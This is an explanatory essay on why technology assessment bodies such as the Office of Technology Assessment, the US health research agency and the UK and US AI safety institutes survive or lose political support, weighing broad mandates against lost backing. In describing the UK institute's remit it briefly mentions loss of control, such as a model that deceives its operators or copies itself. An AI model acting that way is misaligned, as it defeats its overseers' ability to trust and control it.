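# Broad societal mandates and the political survival of technology assessment bodies

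## What technology assessment bodies do and what it means for one to survive

Technology assessment is the organised study of the probable effects of a technology, good and bad, to inform public decisions. Governments have paid expert bodies to do it since the early 1970s, on subjects from generic drugs and missile defence to, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). A legislature asks a body to study everything that a new technology may do to society, including who profits from it and who loses work. Some of the findings then displease a politician with a say over the body's budget. Instead of refuting them, that politician can cut the body's funding, replace its director or narrow the questions it studies.

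A technology assessment body's remit is the set of questions a government asks it to answer. A broad remit gives the body more to study and may lead it to offend more people. A remit limited to national threats, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime, may seem safer for the same experts. Whether it is safer, and what it leaves unstudied, depends on what "broad" and "survive" mean, and people use both words loosely.

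### The bodies and their first remits

Technology assessment has no single authoritative definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), and in practice people rely on an American law for one. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give legislators "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, including its physical, biological, economic, social and political effects. Congress also told the office to trace cause and effect where possible, compare other ways of reaching the same goal, and identify where the research was too thin to support an estimate.

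Two other offices already advised Congress in 1972, so the OTA's founders had to explain why it needed a third. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) began as an auditor of federal spending, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, began as a reference service for legislators. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican who argued for the OTA that year, told the House that the GAO did its work "after the water is over the dam". In 1974 Congress added the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what the budget and proposed laws will cost. The GAO, CRS and CBO all still advise Congress.

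Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, finds two motives behind the Act. Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat whose House subcommittee developed the idea from 1966, wanted early warning of the damage that technology might do, above all to the environment. Many of his colleagues wanted expert advice that did not come from the president's own agencies, and Kunkle attributes the bill's passage to this second motive. The difference affected the OTA's work from the start. The members of Congress who oversaw it limited it to questions from committees, and the general watch on new technology that Daddario had imagined never developed, so the OTA's work was narrower than its written remit.

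The same gap opened at the AI institutes. The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of an international summit at Bletchley Park. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave the new body the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Its staff would test advanced models in four areas:

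- abilities that help people do harm, such as cyber-crime or the making of weapons;
- societal impacts, including bias, privacy harms, manipulation, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions;
- the strength of a model's safeguards;
- loss of control, for example a model that deceives its operators or copies itself.

Ministers promoted this broad mandate in their press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, where they promised work on all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

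The White House had announced an American counterpart the day before, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the US institute would evaluate dangerous capabilities, partly by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on labelling AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) added that the institute would provide test environments where researchers could "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts".

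Seven months later the emphasis was narrower. *U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Kelly, 2024), a set of slides that Kelly presented as the institute's director, gave the initial focus of testing as "capabilities that could pose a threat to national security". One line on a slide about where to begin is not a new remit, but it dates from the administration that had written the broad remit, a year before the next one removed "safety" from the institute's name. The institute therefore leaned towards security both before and after that change, which matters for any comparison of the two periods.

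### Four dimensions of breadth

Whether the British and American AI safety institutes had broad mandates depends on which of four kinds of breadth is meant. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as specialists without "catch-all" responsibility for AI, and reports that critics thought them too specialised and likely to neglect fairness and bias. Yet a reader of the founding documents could fairly call the British and American remits sweeping.

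The breadth of a body's mandate depends on its subjects, clients, functions and audience. Its subjects may range from one hazard of one technology to every effect of all technologies. Its clients are the people who may put questions to it and expect an answer. Its functions may include one or more of testing, advising, recommending and regulating. The European Union's AI Office, for instance, tests models as AI safety institutes do but also regulates the whole AI market in the Union, so its functions are far broader than theirs. A body's audience is whoever may read its results, from a few officials in private to the general public.

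Three bodies, each as it stood near its founding or, for the CRS, in the early 1970s, fall in quite different places.

| Dimension | OTA, 1972 | CRS, early 1970s | UK institute, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Effects of any technology | Anything before Congress | Advanced AI, from weapons to bias and trust |
| Clients | Committee chairs, its own board, its director | Committees and individual members | Government, regulators, other countries, companies, researchers, the public |
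| Functions | Advises; makes no policy recommendations; runs no laboratories | Researches and advises | Tests models, does research, advises; does not regulate or decide on releases |
| Audience | Committees, with public release as an option | Mostly Congress itself | Governments, companies and the public, "as appropriate" |

The CRS covered the widest range of subjects of the three and perhaps attracted the least controversy, which its director, Lester Jayson, attributed largely to its audience. When the House considered in 1970 whether the CRS could take on technology assessment, Jayson pointed to the drawbacks. He told the subcommittee that the service had never had to defend its studies in public, and he quoted a colleague in the field, E. Wenk, who held that any serious assessment "is sure to be controversial". A body that answers a legislator's question in a private memorandum can cover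 abortion, taxes and nuclear power with little trouble, but the same answer in a public report quickly draws opposition.

Industry critics of Daddario's bill suspected that advice on technology would turn into control of it, and called the idea "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that he had no intention of regulating "every gadget that comes down". The 1972 Act reflects this worry by allowing the OTA to present options while leaving the decisions to Congress.

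The dimensions also change together. When a government moves a body towards security, for example from studying bias to studying bioweapons, the body covers fewer subjects and often reaches fewer readers, because findings about weapons are hard to publish. Even the OTA, whose reports could go to the public, had to withhold whatever the security statutes covered.

### What survival consists of

Political survival has five parts: the body exists, has funding, keeps its staff, decides its own findings, and may publish them. Because an expert body can lose one of these and keep the others, a yes-or-no measure of survival misses most of what politicians can do to it.

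The OTA, the most famous technology assessment body to shut down, is the extreme case. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but never repealed the Act, so the office still exists in law, without board members or staff. In 2019 the House voted $6.0 million to bring it back, but the final spending law left the money out. If legal existence were the only test, the OTA would have survived for more than fifty years.

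The US institute's loss is less complete. It is now on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to the version that PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026), its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still existed and had staff at work, but its control over its own findings was in doubt. It had not stopped publishing altogether. Sixteen days later, NIST's notice *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked the public to comment on a draft document from the center. (Uplift means the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.) But the draft was about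 testing methods, which tend to be less embarrassing to others than test results.

A change of name is weak evidence of whether a technology assessment body has survived. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but finding out whether it lost anything else requires looking at its budget, its researchers and what they have published since.

Jayson said in 1970 that an agency taking on technology assessment would need respect, lasting public support, and insulation from powerful factions and their political friends to protect it against all this. He added that no government agency had all of these.

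### Misuse, accident and structural risk

An assessment body's remit also determines which harms it looks for. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents misses a third kind, structural risk. In misuse, a person uses the technology to do harm, such as by generating fake audio or video for automated phishing. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises from how a technology changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, and that can't be traced to a single attacker or malfunction.

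They illustrate the idea with the European railway system before the First World War. On one well-known reading, railways that worked as designed helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive powers into a general war, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. For AI, the two authors mention the displacement of workers, the erosion of privacy, and monopoly if the technology favours firms that are already large. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, has since applied the category to the rapid spread of advanced AI through whole industries.

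A risk is structural, unlike the other two kinds, if the danger would have been much the same had one person been less malicious or one engineer more careful, because its cause then lies in the situation. Real cases are often mixed. Investigators found that the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018 had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The death was an accident that competition had made more likely.

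Model evaluation, the testing of an AI model's abilities and safeguards, can reveal that a model helps with a weapon or deceives its operators, but it cannot detect a monopoly. Finding that kind of harm requires economists and social scientists, with access to data about use, to measure what happens in firms, labour markets and elections once people use the model. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible for the UK institute, warned in her foreword to its founding paper of upheaval in labour markets and of unaccountable power in the hands of a few. The four areas for early testing included democracy and trust but neither of these risks, although the paper left room for later work on "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects". Some structural risks therefore had only a weak place in the institute's remit even when it was at its broadest.

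### Four views of why such bodies fall

On one view, a broad remit itself puts a technology assessment body at risk. A body that studies jobs, fairness and elections as well as weapons takes on questions that already divide the parties. Sooner or later it publishes something that one party hates, and it acquires a partisan perception, which is the belief among that party's politicians that it serves the other party, whether or not its work is biased. If so, limiting the body to security is a sensible retreat, and a director who insists on a broad remit may get it closed.

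Others think expert bodies close when too few legislators need them, whether their mandates are broad or narrow. Blaming breadth alone is hard to square with the survival of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which covers a broad range of subjects. It is also hard to square with a complaint, recorded by the CRS, that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) answered to a narrow constituency in Congress.

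Security framing means presenting a body's work as protection against threats to the nation. Its critics argue that it does harm even where it keeps a body funded, because it moves decisions towards officials who work in secret and leaves nobody watching structural risks. A body that survives this way may no longer serve most of its purpose.

The most hopeful view is that good design can give a body both a broad remit and a long life, through its legal basis, governing board, funding source or a division of labour among several bodies. The OTA challenges this view because Congress ended its funding even though its founding law gave it a board with six members from each chamber, half from each party.

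## The case that a broad remit invites political attack

Politicians usually attack an expert body over a finding that hurts someone they listen to, rather than over the breadth of its remit. People who favour narrow remits argue that each added subject makes such a finding more likely.

### How each new subject adds opponents

When a government body tests whether AI models help people make biological weapons, the companies that build the models may dislike its results, but no interest group wants pathogens to be easier to get. If ministers also ask the body whether hiring software treats applicants fairly, its findings can embarrass the software's makers and every employer who bought it. If they add the effect of AI on jobs, then unions, business associations and the finance ministry all gain an interest in its conclusions.

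As a hypothetical example, suppose each subject has an independent 5 per cent chance per year of producing a finding that makes a powerful enemy. A body with ten subjects then runs a yearly risk of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. But real subjects differ a good deal in risk. If nine of the ten carry a 1 per cent risk and the tenth carries 30 per cent, the total is about 36 per cent. Dropping the tenth subject cuts the total to about 9 per cent, while dropping the other nine cuts it only to 30 per cent. The argument is therefore stronger against particular subjects than against breadth itself.

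Bias, speech and employment are likely candidates for that tenth subject, because the parties already disagree about them. A finding that a social media filter removes more conservative posts than liberal ones supports a Republican complaint, and the opposite finding supports the Democratic reply. Either way, a body that one party's voters help pay for has supported the other party's case, and it can look partisan even if the study is flawless.

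The people who gain from a finding also tend to be quieter than the people who lose from it. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government programmes by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Where a few bear the costs and many share the benefits, the few organise, and the agency faces a hostile interest group with little organised support. Much technology assessment fits this pattern. A warning about a faulty product helps millions of people slightly and costs one industry a great deal. Security work, by contrast, has organised beneficiaries, since defence ministries, intelligence services and police forces want the results and can defend the budget.

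A broad remit also almost inevitably overlaps with the work of other institutions. Labour ministries study jobs, equality regulators study discrimination, and universities study both. A legislator who wants to close the body can therefore argue that it duplicates their work, without disputing its findings or opposing its purpose.

### Wilson and Carpenter on agency autonomy

Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) is usually cited for the view that agencies benefit from staying narrow. He advised agency heads who want autonomy to look for tasks that nobody else performs, refuse tasks far from the agency's core mission, and avoid tasks that bring divided or hostile constituencies. This contradicts the common belief that bureaucrats always want more power and money. A review by a policy consultant who writes as davekasten highlights some of Wilson's examples. The FBI did not want funding for narcotics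 work because it could not "solve" drug trafficking as it could solve a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give up the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget.

The Social Security Administration shows what may happen to an agency that can't refuse a new task. It had been good at sending pensions to old people on time, and its staff liked the work. Then it also had to decide who was disabled enough to receive benefits, which meant turning people down. It missed deadlines, morale collapsed, and it fell into a long conflict with Congress. Such cases show that officials will give up money to keep a clear mission, but not that the agencies that refused new tasks lasted longer. The Social Security Administration survived taking on its new task.

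Daniel Carpenter, another political scientist, explains autonomy by reputation. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a study of American government departments between 1862 and 1928, he argued that the Post Office and the Agriculture Department won unusual freedom because people in both parties and many walks of life believed they could do things nobody else could. Overruling them therefore hurt politicians politically. An advocate of narrow remits can add that such a reputation has to be for something in particular, and that a new body working on a dozen subjects may not become known for any of them.

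Carpenter's history gives this argument only partial support. The successful departments he describes used their reputations to take on new work, such as rural mail delivery, and drew strength from the variety of their supporters. That suggests starting narrow and widening later rather than staying narrow. Either version is hard to test because scholars have not agreed on what autonomy is or how to measure it, a problem that *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, 2019) points out.

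### The back-pain guideline

The best-documented case of an expert body narrowing its work after an attack comes from American medicine. In 1989 Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research to find out which treatments work. Doctors in different regions treated the same conditions differently, and legislators hoped that better evidence would also save money. Rockefeller (1995) recalled in a speech for the Senate record, *The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research*, that members of both parties had worked together to establish the agency.

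The fullest account of what followed is *Are Appropriators Actually Authorizers in Sheep's Clothing?* (Ginieczki, 2010), a dissertation by the agency's congressional liaison, who saw many of the events firsthand, though from the agency's side. He reports that congressional staff put "Policy" in the agency's name to make it sound like more than a research office, because health services research was hard to sell. The agency's budget grew from $53 million at the start to $162 million in 1995.

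Besides funding research, the agency published clinical practice guidelines, which advise doctors on treating a condition. Each one could anger a different group. An encyclopedia article on the *Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*, the agency's later name, mentions that a guideline on cataracts worried eye doctors and that drug companies worried about sales of new medicines. The guideline on low back pain did the most damage. Its expert panel found no evidence to support spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, and the surgeons who perform it lobbied members of the House subcommittee that set the agency's budget.

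By then the agency also looked partisan. It had run estimates for President Clinton's failed health care reform, which the Republicans who took control of the House in January 1995 detested. The House Budget Committee accused the agency of playing an "advocacy role" and recommended ending its funding. At a hearing that year Henry Bonilla, a Texas Republican, told the agency's head, Clifton Gaus, that reputable surgeons thought the back-pain study was biased against them. Bonilla said the perception was so strong that "it may as well be real, whether it is or not". Other members complained that the agency duplicated guidelines that private medical societies already wrote.

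The House rejected an amendment to eliminate the agency's funding but voted to cut its budget to $65 million. However, House leaders had privately agreed to accept the Senate's higher figure. The agency ended up with $125 million for 1996, more than a fifth less than the year before, and cut its existing grants and contracts by 25 per cent.

The agency then narrowed its remit. Gaus told the subcommittee in 1996 that it would stop developing guidelines, and the committee applauded the decision in its next report. A new director, John Eisenberg, spent the following years visiting members of Congress from both parties. He was a friend of Senator Bill Frist, a Republican heart surgeon, whose 1999 law renewed the agency's legal authority. The law removed the duty to support guidelines and renamed the agency the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The new name dropped the word "Policy",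 which staff had added in 1989 to win support but which had become a liability within ten years.

Congress rewarded the agency's smaller role. *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (Gray et al., 2003) describes support for the 1999 law as overwhelming. When the Institute of Medicine estimated that year that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans annually, the Senate's budget subcommittee on health gave the agency $50 million to lead the response. By 2025 the agency, once marked for abolition, had a total budget of $496 million, not adjusted for inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) Budget* (2026).

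The agency gave up some of its independence in return. Ginieczki was in almost daily contact with Senate staff about the medical-errors money, and they told the agency to follow the committee's instructions as written. Outside researchers complained that directed projects were crowding out studies they had proposed. Of the five parts of survival, the agency kept its existence and regained its funding, but Congress chose more of its research questions.

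It is uncertain how much the narrowing contributed to the agency's recovery. It cannot explain the rescue, because House leaders agreed to the Senate's figure in 1995, before the agency gave up its guidelines. It may explain the later growth, but so may Eisenberg's connections, the report on medical errors and the agency's new supporters. Managed Care (1999), a trade magazine, credited the recovery to health agencies and trade groups that had come to value the agency's research. The agency also gave up only its guidelines, not the subjects they covered, and could still fund studies of back pain. Its history is therefore better evidence that telling professionals what to do invites political attack than that studying many subjects does.

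### What narrowing did not prevent after 2025

The protection lasted about 25 years. In March 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would merge the agency into a new Office of Strategy as part of a reorganisation of the health department. KFF Health News' *What's Lost* reported that the administration fired about half of the remaining staff on 1 April. The workforce fell from 298 in fiscal 2024 to 103 in December 2025, the sharpest fall among the 17 health department agencies compared in Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked*.

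Congress rejected the merger and voted $345 million for 2026, a cut of about 6 per cent, according to the Washington newspaper Roll Call. The administration didn't spend most of it. By late July 2026 the agency had spent less than $15 million on grants, and about three-quarters of its staff had gone since the president took office, according to *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (Allen, 2026). The agency had also begun terminating active grants on 15 July, at least 150 of them according to *The Research Was Working. Then AHRQ Funding Stopped* (AcademyHealth, 2026), published by a group that represents researchers in the field and lobbies for the agency. In October, GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services—Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality* concluded that the department's handling of 2025 funds had broken the Impoundment Control Act, which limits a president's power to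 withhold money that Congress has voted.

Critics found the cuts strange because patient safety, according to Allen, is uncontroversial. But in its 2027 budget request, the administration proposed removing a third of the agency's funding, called much of its research "wasteful or duplicative", and accused it of pushing "radical gender ideology". The old charges of duplication and partisanship had returned long after the guidelines were gone.

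The strategy of the 1990s had aimed to win support in Congress, and it still worked there. AcademyHealth reported that in November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed about $330 million for the next year, with instructions to keep enough staff and a working grant programme. But a president hostile to the agency could fire the people who manage the grants, and support in Congress could not make up for that, at least not quickly.

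### The same argument about AI institutes

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, made the best-known case for a narrow AI institute. He announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the change brought the government "into line with public expectations" of such a body, but he cited no survey or consultation as evidence of those expectations.

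Kyle said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, not on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department was handling those issues through its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly, and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination. He also wanted the institute to take seriously the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves".

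Kyle did not mention political attack, though a minister would be unlikely to give that reason in public. He cited the nature of the institute and a division of labour within government. But parties quarrel over the subjects he excluded, and he announced a new team for criminal misuse in the same letter, so he was not simply asking the institute to do less. In his written parliamentary statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected priorities that the staff had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the ministers' promise in 2023 to cover bias and misinformation.

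The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2025), a think tank, agreed with Kyle that the institute had always worked mainly on extreme risks. But it thought the announcement had only drawn attention to the institute's limited relevance, a poor result for a change meant to match what the public wanted.

Others argue for a narrow institute on grounds of competence. Araujo and colleagues say one reason to define safety narrowly is that specialised government agencies will deal better with AI's effects in different sectors. In 2023 the UK government argued that only governments can test models for national security risks, because the tests need very sensitive knowledge. If that is right, security testing is the task that critics could least easily call duplication, and the one Wilson's advice would favour.

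Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) urged Congress to make the US institute permanent and to confine it to "specific, realistic risks relating to national security and public safety". It objected to the word "safety" partly because the word evokes speculation about machines escaping control, and it preferred the new British label. It also noted that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had promised to sponsor a bill giving the institute legal authority.

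The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) came closest to arguing that a broad remit invites partisan attack. It observed that some people had stretched "AI safety" to include emotional harm, "a highly partisan issue". But the group also opposed Britain's narrower remit, because covering only harms with a clear perpetrator leaves out AI systems that malfunction in power grids or financial markets. It compared this to worrying about who flies an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is safe.

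These advocates do not mean the same thing by "narrow". The Center for AI Policy would have excluded some social questions but kept accidents. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, called for "a clear mandate focused on large-scale AI risks", including loss of control, a risk Brookings dismissed as fantasy. It selected risks by scale, whether or not an attacker was involved. The memo noted bills from both parties in both chambers to give the US institute a legal basis, as the case for a narrow remit predicts for a body with a security focus. But it also called the institute's funding precarious and put it at $10 million a year, about a tenth of its British counterpart's, so legislators may support a narrow body without funding it well.

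### Evidence that would weaken the view

If broad bodies regularly outlasted narrow ones under the same legislature, that would count against the view that a broad remit invites political attack. The Congressional Research Service, which has a broader remit than the Office of Technology Assessment had, did outlast it. Defenders of narrow remits can reply that the service works mostly in private, but that would explain its survival by its audience rather than its range of subjects.

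Attacks on narrow bodies, such as those on the health agency after 2025, would also count against the claim that a broad remit invites attack. A defender can answer that the agency had drifted back into divisive subjects, since the 2027 budget request included a complaint about gender. But almost any body will have published something divisive in 25 years, so a defender could almost always find an offending study afterwards. A fair test has to identify the risky subjects before the attack. The attacks on American bodies that monitored misinformation offer another test, because officials presented much of that work as security.

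Finally, some public bodies may be able to study a divisive question without becoming a target. Brookings notes that the US standards agency NIST has tested facial recognition software since 2017 and ranked it by how accurately it identifies people of different sexes, ages and races. This is in effect a study of bias, but NIST confines it to measurement, and developers submit their products voluntarily. If such programmes usually last, a body's choice of method and its relations with industry matter more than whether "bias" appears in its remit.

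## The case that lost political support, and not breadth, ends expert bodies

The surgeons' complaint about the back pain guideline became dangerous to the American health agency in 1995, just after Republicans took control of the House. A rival explanation of why expert bodies fall gives more weight to that election than to the guideline. Any body that has worked for a few years has published something that some politicians dislike. Those politicians can usually do little about it because the body's supporters run the committees that fund it, but the supporters lose those committees when control changes hands.

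The new majority often wants a visible saving, and closing a small office with a technical name is an easy way to offer one. Its leaders then have to consider who would object. If the office wrote mostly for a few committee chairs, most members have never used its work, and the leaders can tell them that universities or another agency will supply the same thing. The leaders still need a public reason, and a broad remit makes one easy to find, since the office has probably published a report on some subject that it arguably had no business studying. Bruce Bimber's history of the OTA explains its end largely in this way. On this account, breadth is an excuse that attackers offer after they have decided to close the office. Breadth may even protect a body, because one that answers questions on farming, medicine and defence has users on many committees.

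The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, an expert office in the US Agriculture Department, fits the pattern. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, recounts that it had annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices, and Southern conservatives with a survey of a Mississippi community that touched on race. The conservative Farm Bureau Federation had consistently opposed it. But the bureau closed only in 1953, after Dwight Eisenhower became president and his agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, gave its functions to two other services.

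### How long agencies live

Single cases can't show how much elections matter, because they can be chosen to fit a conclusion. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made an early count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), comparing the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. His two lists held 421 agencies in total, and 27 of those on the 1923 list, about 15 per cent, had gone by 1973. He concluded that agencies usually last but are not immortal.

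Lewis objected that Kaufman's lists miss many short-lived agencies, because they leave out every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. They also omit agencies outside the departments, and Kaufman suggested causes of closure without testing them. Lewis's own data cover 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, which he found in the *United States Government Manual*, an official handbook that also lists closed agencies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them no longer existed. That is 59 per cent, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* printed it, though Lewis's article gives 62.

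To find what made closure more likely, Lewis estimated the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has lasted until then. If 10 of 100 agencies close in their first year and 9 of the remaining 90 close in their second, the hazard rate is 10 per cent in both years. The method can also use agencies that were still open when the records stopped, even though their full lifespans are unknown. Lewis's data include 251 closures over 6,477 agency-years, or just under 4 per cent a year.

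His statistical model starts from a baseline rate that varies with an agency's age and multiplies it by a factor for each circumstance:

hazard rate = baseline for the agency's age × factor for a hostile president × factor for one-party government × other factors

An agency's hazard rate was about 67 per cent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the one in office when the agency began, which would raise a yearly risk of 4 per cent to nearly 7 per cent. The rate was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as it was under divided government. It was highest for an agency that one party had created while in full control and that then faced the other party in full control. Lewis put the increase there at 236 per cent by adding the separate effects, but the model multiplies them, which gives a rate nearly five times that of an agency under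 a friendly but divided government. A new majority in the House had no reliable effect by itself.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, predicted that an agency's risk of being closed is low in its first year, peaks some years later, and then declines over a long period as the agencies with good records remain. The usual view was that the risk is highest at the start, before an agency has gathered clients. Carpenter, whose work on reputation supports the case for narrow remits, and Lewis reasoned that politicians learn about an agency from rare bad events. These are either failures, in which the agency botches a task, or "defections", in which it acts against the politicians' wishes. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, politicians wait until the damage exceeds both the cost of closing it and the value of learning a little more.

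They tested this on 398 of the agencies, of which 227 had closed. The risk of closure peaked at about five years in most of their estimates and as late as twelve in one. One-party government raised the risk by more than 60 per cent, a somewhat smaller increase than in Lewis's earlier figures.

Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was large, perhaps because closing one costs money at first, for severance pay, moving its functions and concessions to objectors. The effect weakened when they allowed for the number of new agencies each year, but it still counts against the idea that governments close agencies because they need the savings. However, a majority could close a small office during a deficit just to look thrifty, and the Republican leaders who ended the OTA justified it as a cut to the legislature's own budget.

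Carpenter and Lewis also partly blame breadth for the OTA's end. They write that many Republicans resented its expansion into areas outside its original charter, such as health care, but that this did not harm the office until Democrats lost Congress. Their theory allows breadth and lost political support to act together, because a finding that offends the politicians in charge is a kind of defection.

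### Later studies and the limits of the counts

Research outside the United States also finds that politics matters. *The politics of agency death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) applied similar models to British executive agencies, which run services for ministries, over the period 1989 to 2012. It examined changes of government, prime minister and departmental minister, and found that politics mattered more than performance.

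Scholars disagree about how to count agency closures. Lewis counted an agency as closed if its name, location and functions all changed, but not if it was only renamed or moved whole into another agency. Kaufman counted a closure only if the boundary around the group disappeared. Some scholars suspect that Kaufman undercounted closures and Lewis overcounted them, since much of an agency's staff and work can outlast a merger. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), who studied British agencies, also distinguish the end of an agency from the end of its policy.

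Some closures were reorganizations rather than attacks. When the US government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four smaller narcotics agencies to strengthen drug enforcement. Lewis also found that the hazard rate for agency closure was about two and a half times as high in wartime, when presidents rearrange agencies for the war effort.

The evidence has larger gaps for technology assessment. Lewis left out advisory commissions and most research institutions, although he did include the OTA. Neither he nor Carpenter measured how many subjects an agency covered, so their results can't show that broad agencies are as safe as narrow ones. They didn't measure an agency's support directly either, because Carpenter and Lewis thought tracking interest-group support over more than 6,000 agency-years would be too laborious. Their results therefore support the claim about elections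 fairly well, but are hardly a test of the claim that bodies close because few legislators depend on them.

They also record only whether an agency exists. Carpenter and Lewis chose not to study agencies hollowed out by budget cuts, and considered such cases rare. The health agency that lost about three-quarters of its staff after January 2025 would still count as a survivor.

### How legal basis changes the odds

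A president can sign an executive order to end an agency that an earlier order created, and a department head can usually end one created by a departmental decision. An agency that Congress created by law is harder to remove, because opponents need a new law or at least a vote to stop its money. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, adds that such an agency tends to have supporters on both the committee that wrote its law and the committee that votes on its budget. An agency without a law usually has supporters only on the second.

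Carpenter and Lewis's estimates imply that agencies created by law had about 35 per cent of the hazard rate of termination of agencies created by executive order. The figure was about 43 per cent for agencies created by a reorganisation plan, a presidential proposal that took effect unless Congress objected, and about 68 per cent for agencies created by a department. In his 2004 article, Lewis estimates that agencies created by law were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last 15 years than agencies created by any kind of executive action, and 20 to 30 points more likely to last 50.

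The US AI institute was also created by a department, but the comparison is rough because Lewis left out offices too small to be listed in the government manual.

Agencies required to draw their leaders from both parties also lasted longer, although only 23 had such a rule. Agencies under boards or commissions closed sooner than those under a single head, so having a board did not help by itself. Lewis argues that protective rules weaken the president's hold on an agency, which keeps its work closer to what the middle of Congress wants and gives Congress less reason to end it.

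The OTA had its own law, a board with equal numbers from each party, and a budget that the president's budget office did not control, yet it lasted only 23 years. These protections guard mainly against a president, but Congress closed the OTA. Such protections may also be temporary. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which follows every agency in Sweden's executive from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies to undo the protections that earlier governments built in.

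Part of the legal advantage may also come from political support rather than the law itself. Congress is more likely to pass a law for an agency that many members want, and those members would probably defend it anyway. Lewis controlled for an agency's type of work and for divided government at its creation, but he says he lacked a measure of the agency's supporters.

Events since 2025 show that a law may do little to protect an agency's staff. Government Executive (2026) reported that the administration had cut the federal civilian workforce by 209,775 people, or 9 per cent. The Department of Education, which Congress created by law in 1979, lost 69 per cent of its staff. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* notes that Congress continued to support the programmes that the departing employees ran. According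 to a timeline by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, a district judge found mass firings unlawful in September 2025 but said the Supreme Court had made clear it would let them stand.

The cuts closely followed the president's preferences. American University (2026) found losses of 92 per cent at the foreign aid agency USAID and 51 per cent at the Council on Environmental Quality, against 1 per cent at the Department of Homeland Security and 6 per cent at Veterans Affairs. R-bloggers' *Political ideology and DOGE layoffs* reproduced an early analysis by the political scientist Adam Bonica, which found that layoffs fell disproportionately on agencies with a liberal reputation. (DOGE was the administration's cost-cutting office.) Both results fit the view that bodies need support from those in power. The small loss at Homeland Security also fits the view that security work is safer,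 but Veterans Affairs lost almost as little and is not a security department. A liberal reputation is different from a broad remit, although studying divisive subjects may help to give a body that reputation.

### Where the two explanations disagree

The explanation that an expert body "lost support" can become as vague as the explanation that it was "too broad" unless someone measures its support before it is attacked, for instance by counting the committees from each party that asked it for work.

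The health agency is a hard case for both explanations. After it gave up its work on guidelines, it survived changes of party in the White House in 2001, 2009, 2017 and 2021, which could be due to either its narrower mandate or the supporters it had gained in Congress. Neither the mandate nor the supporters protected its staff in 2025.

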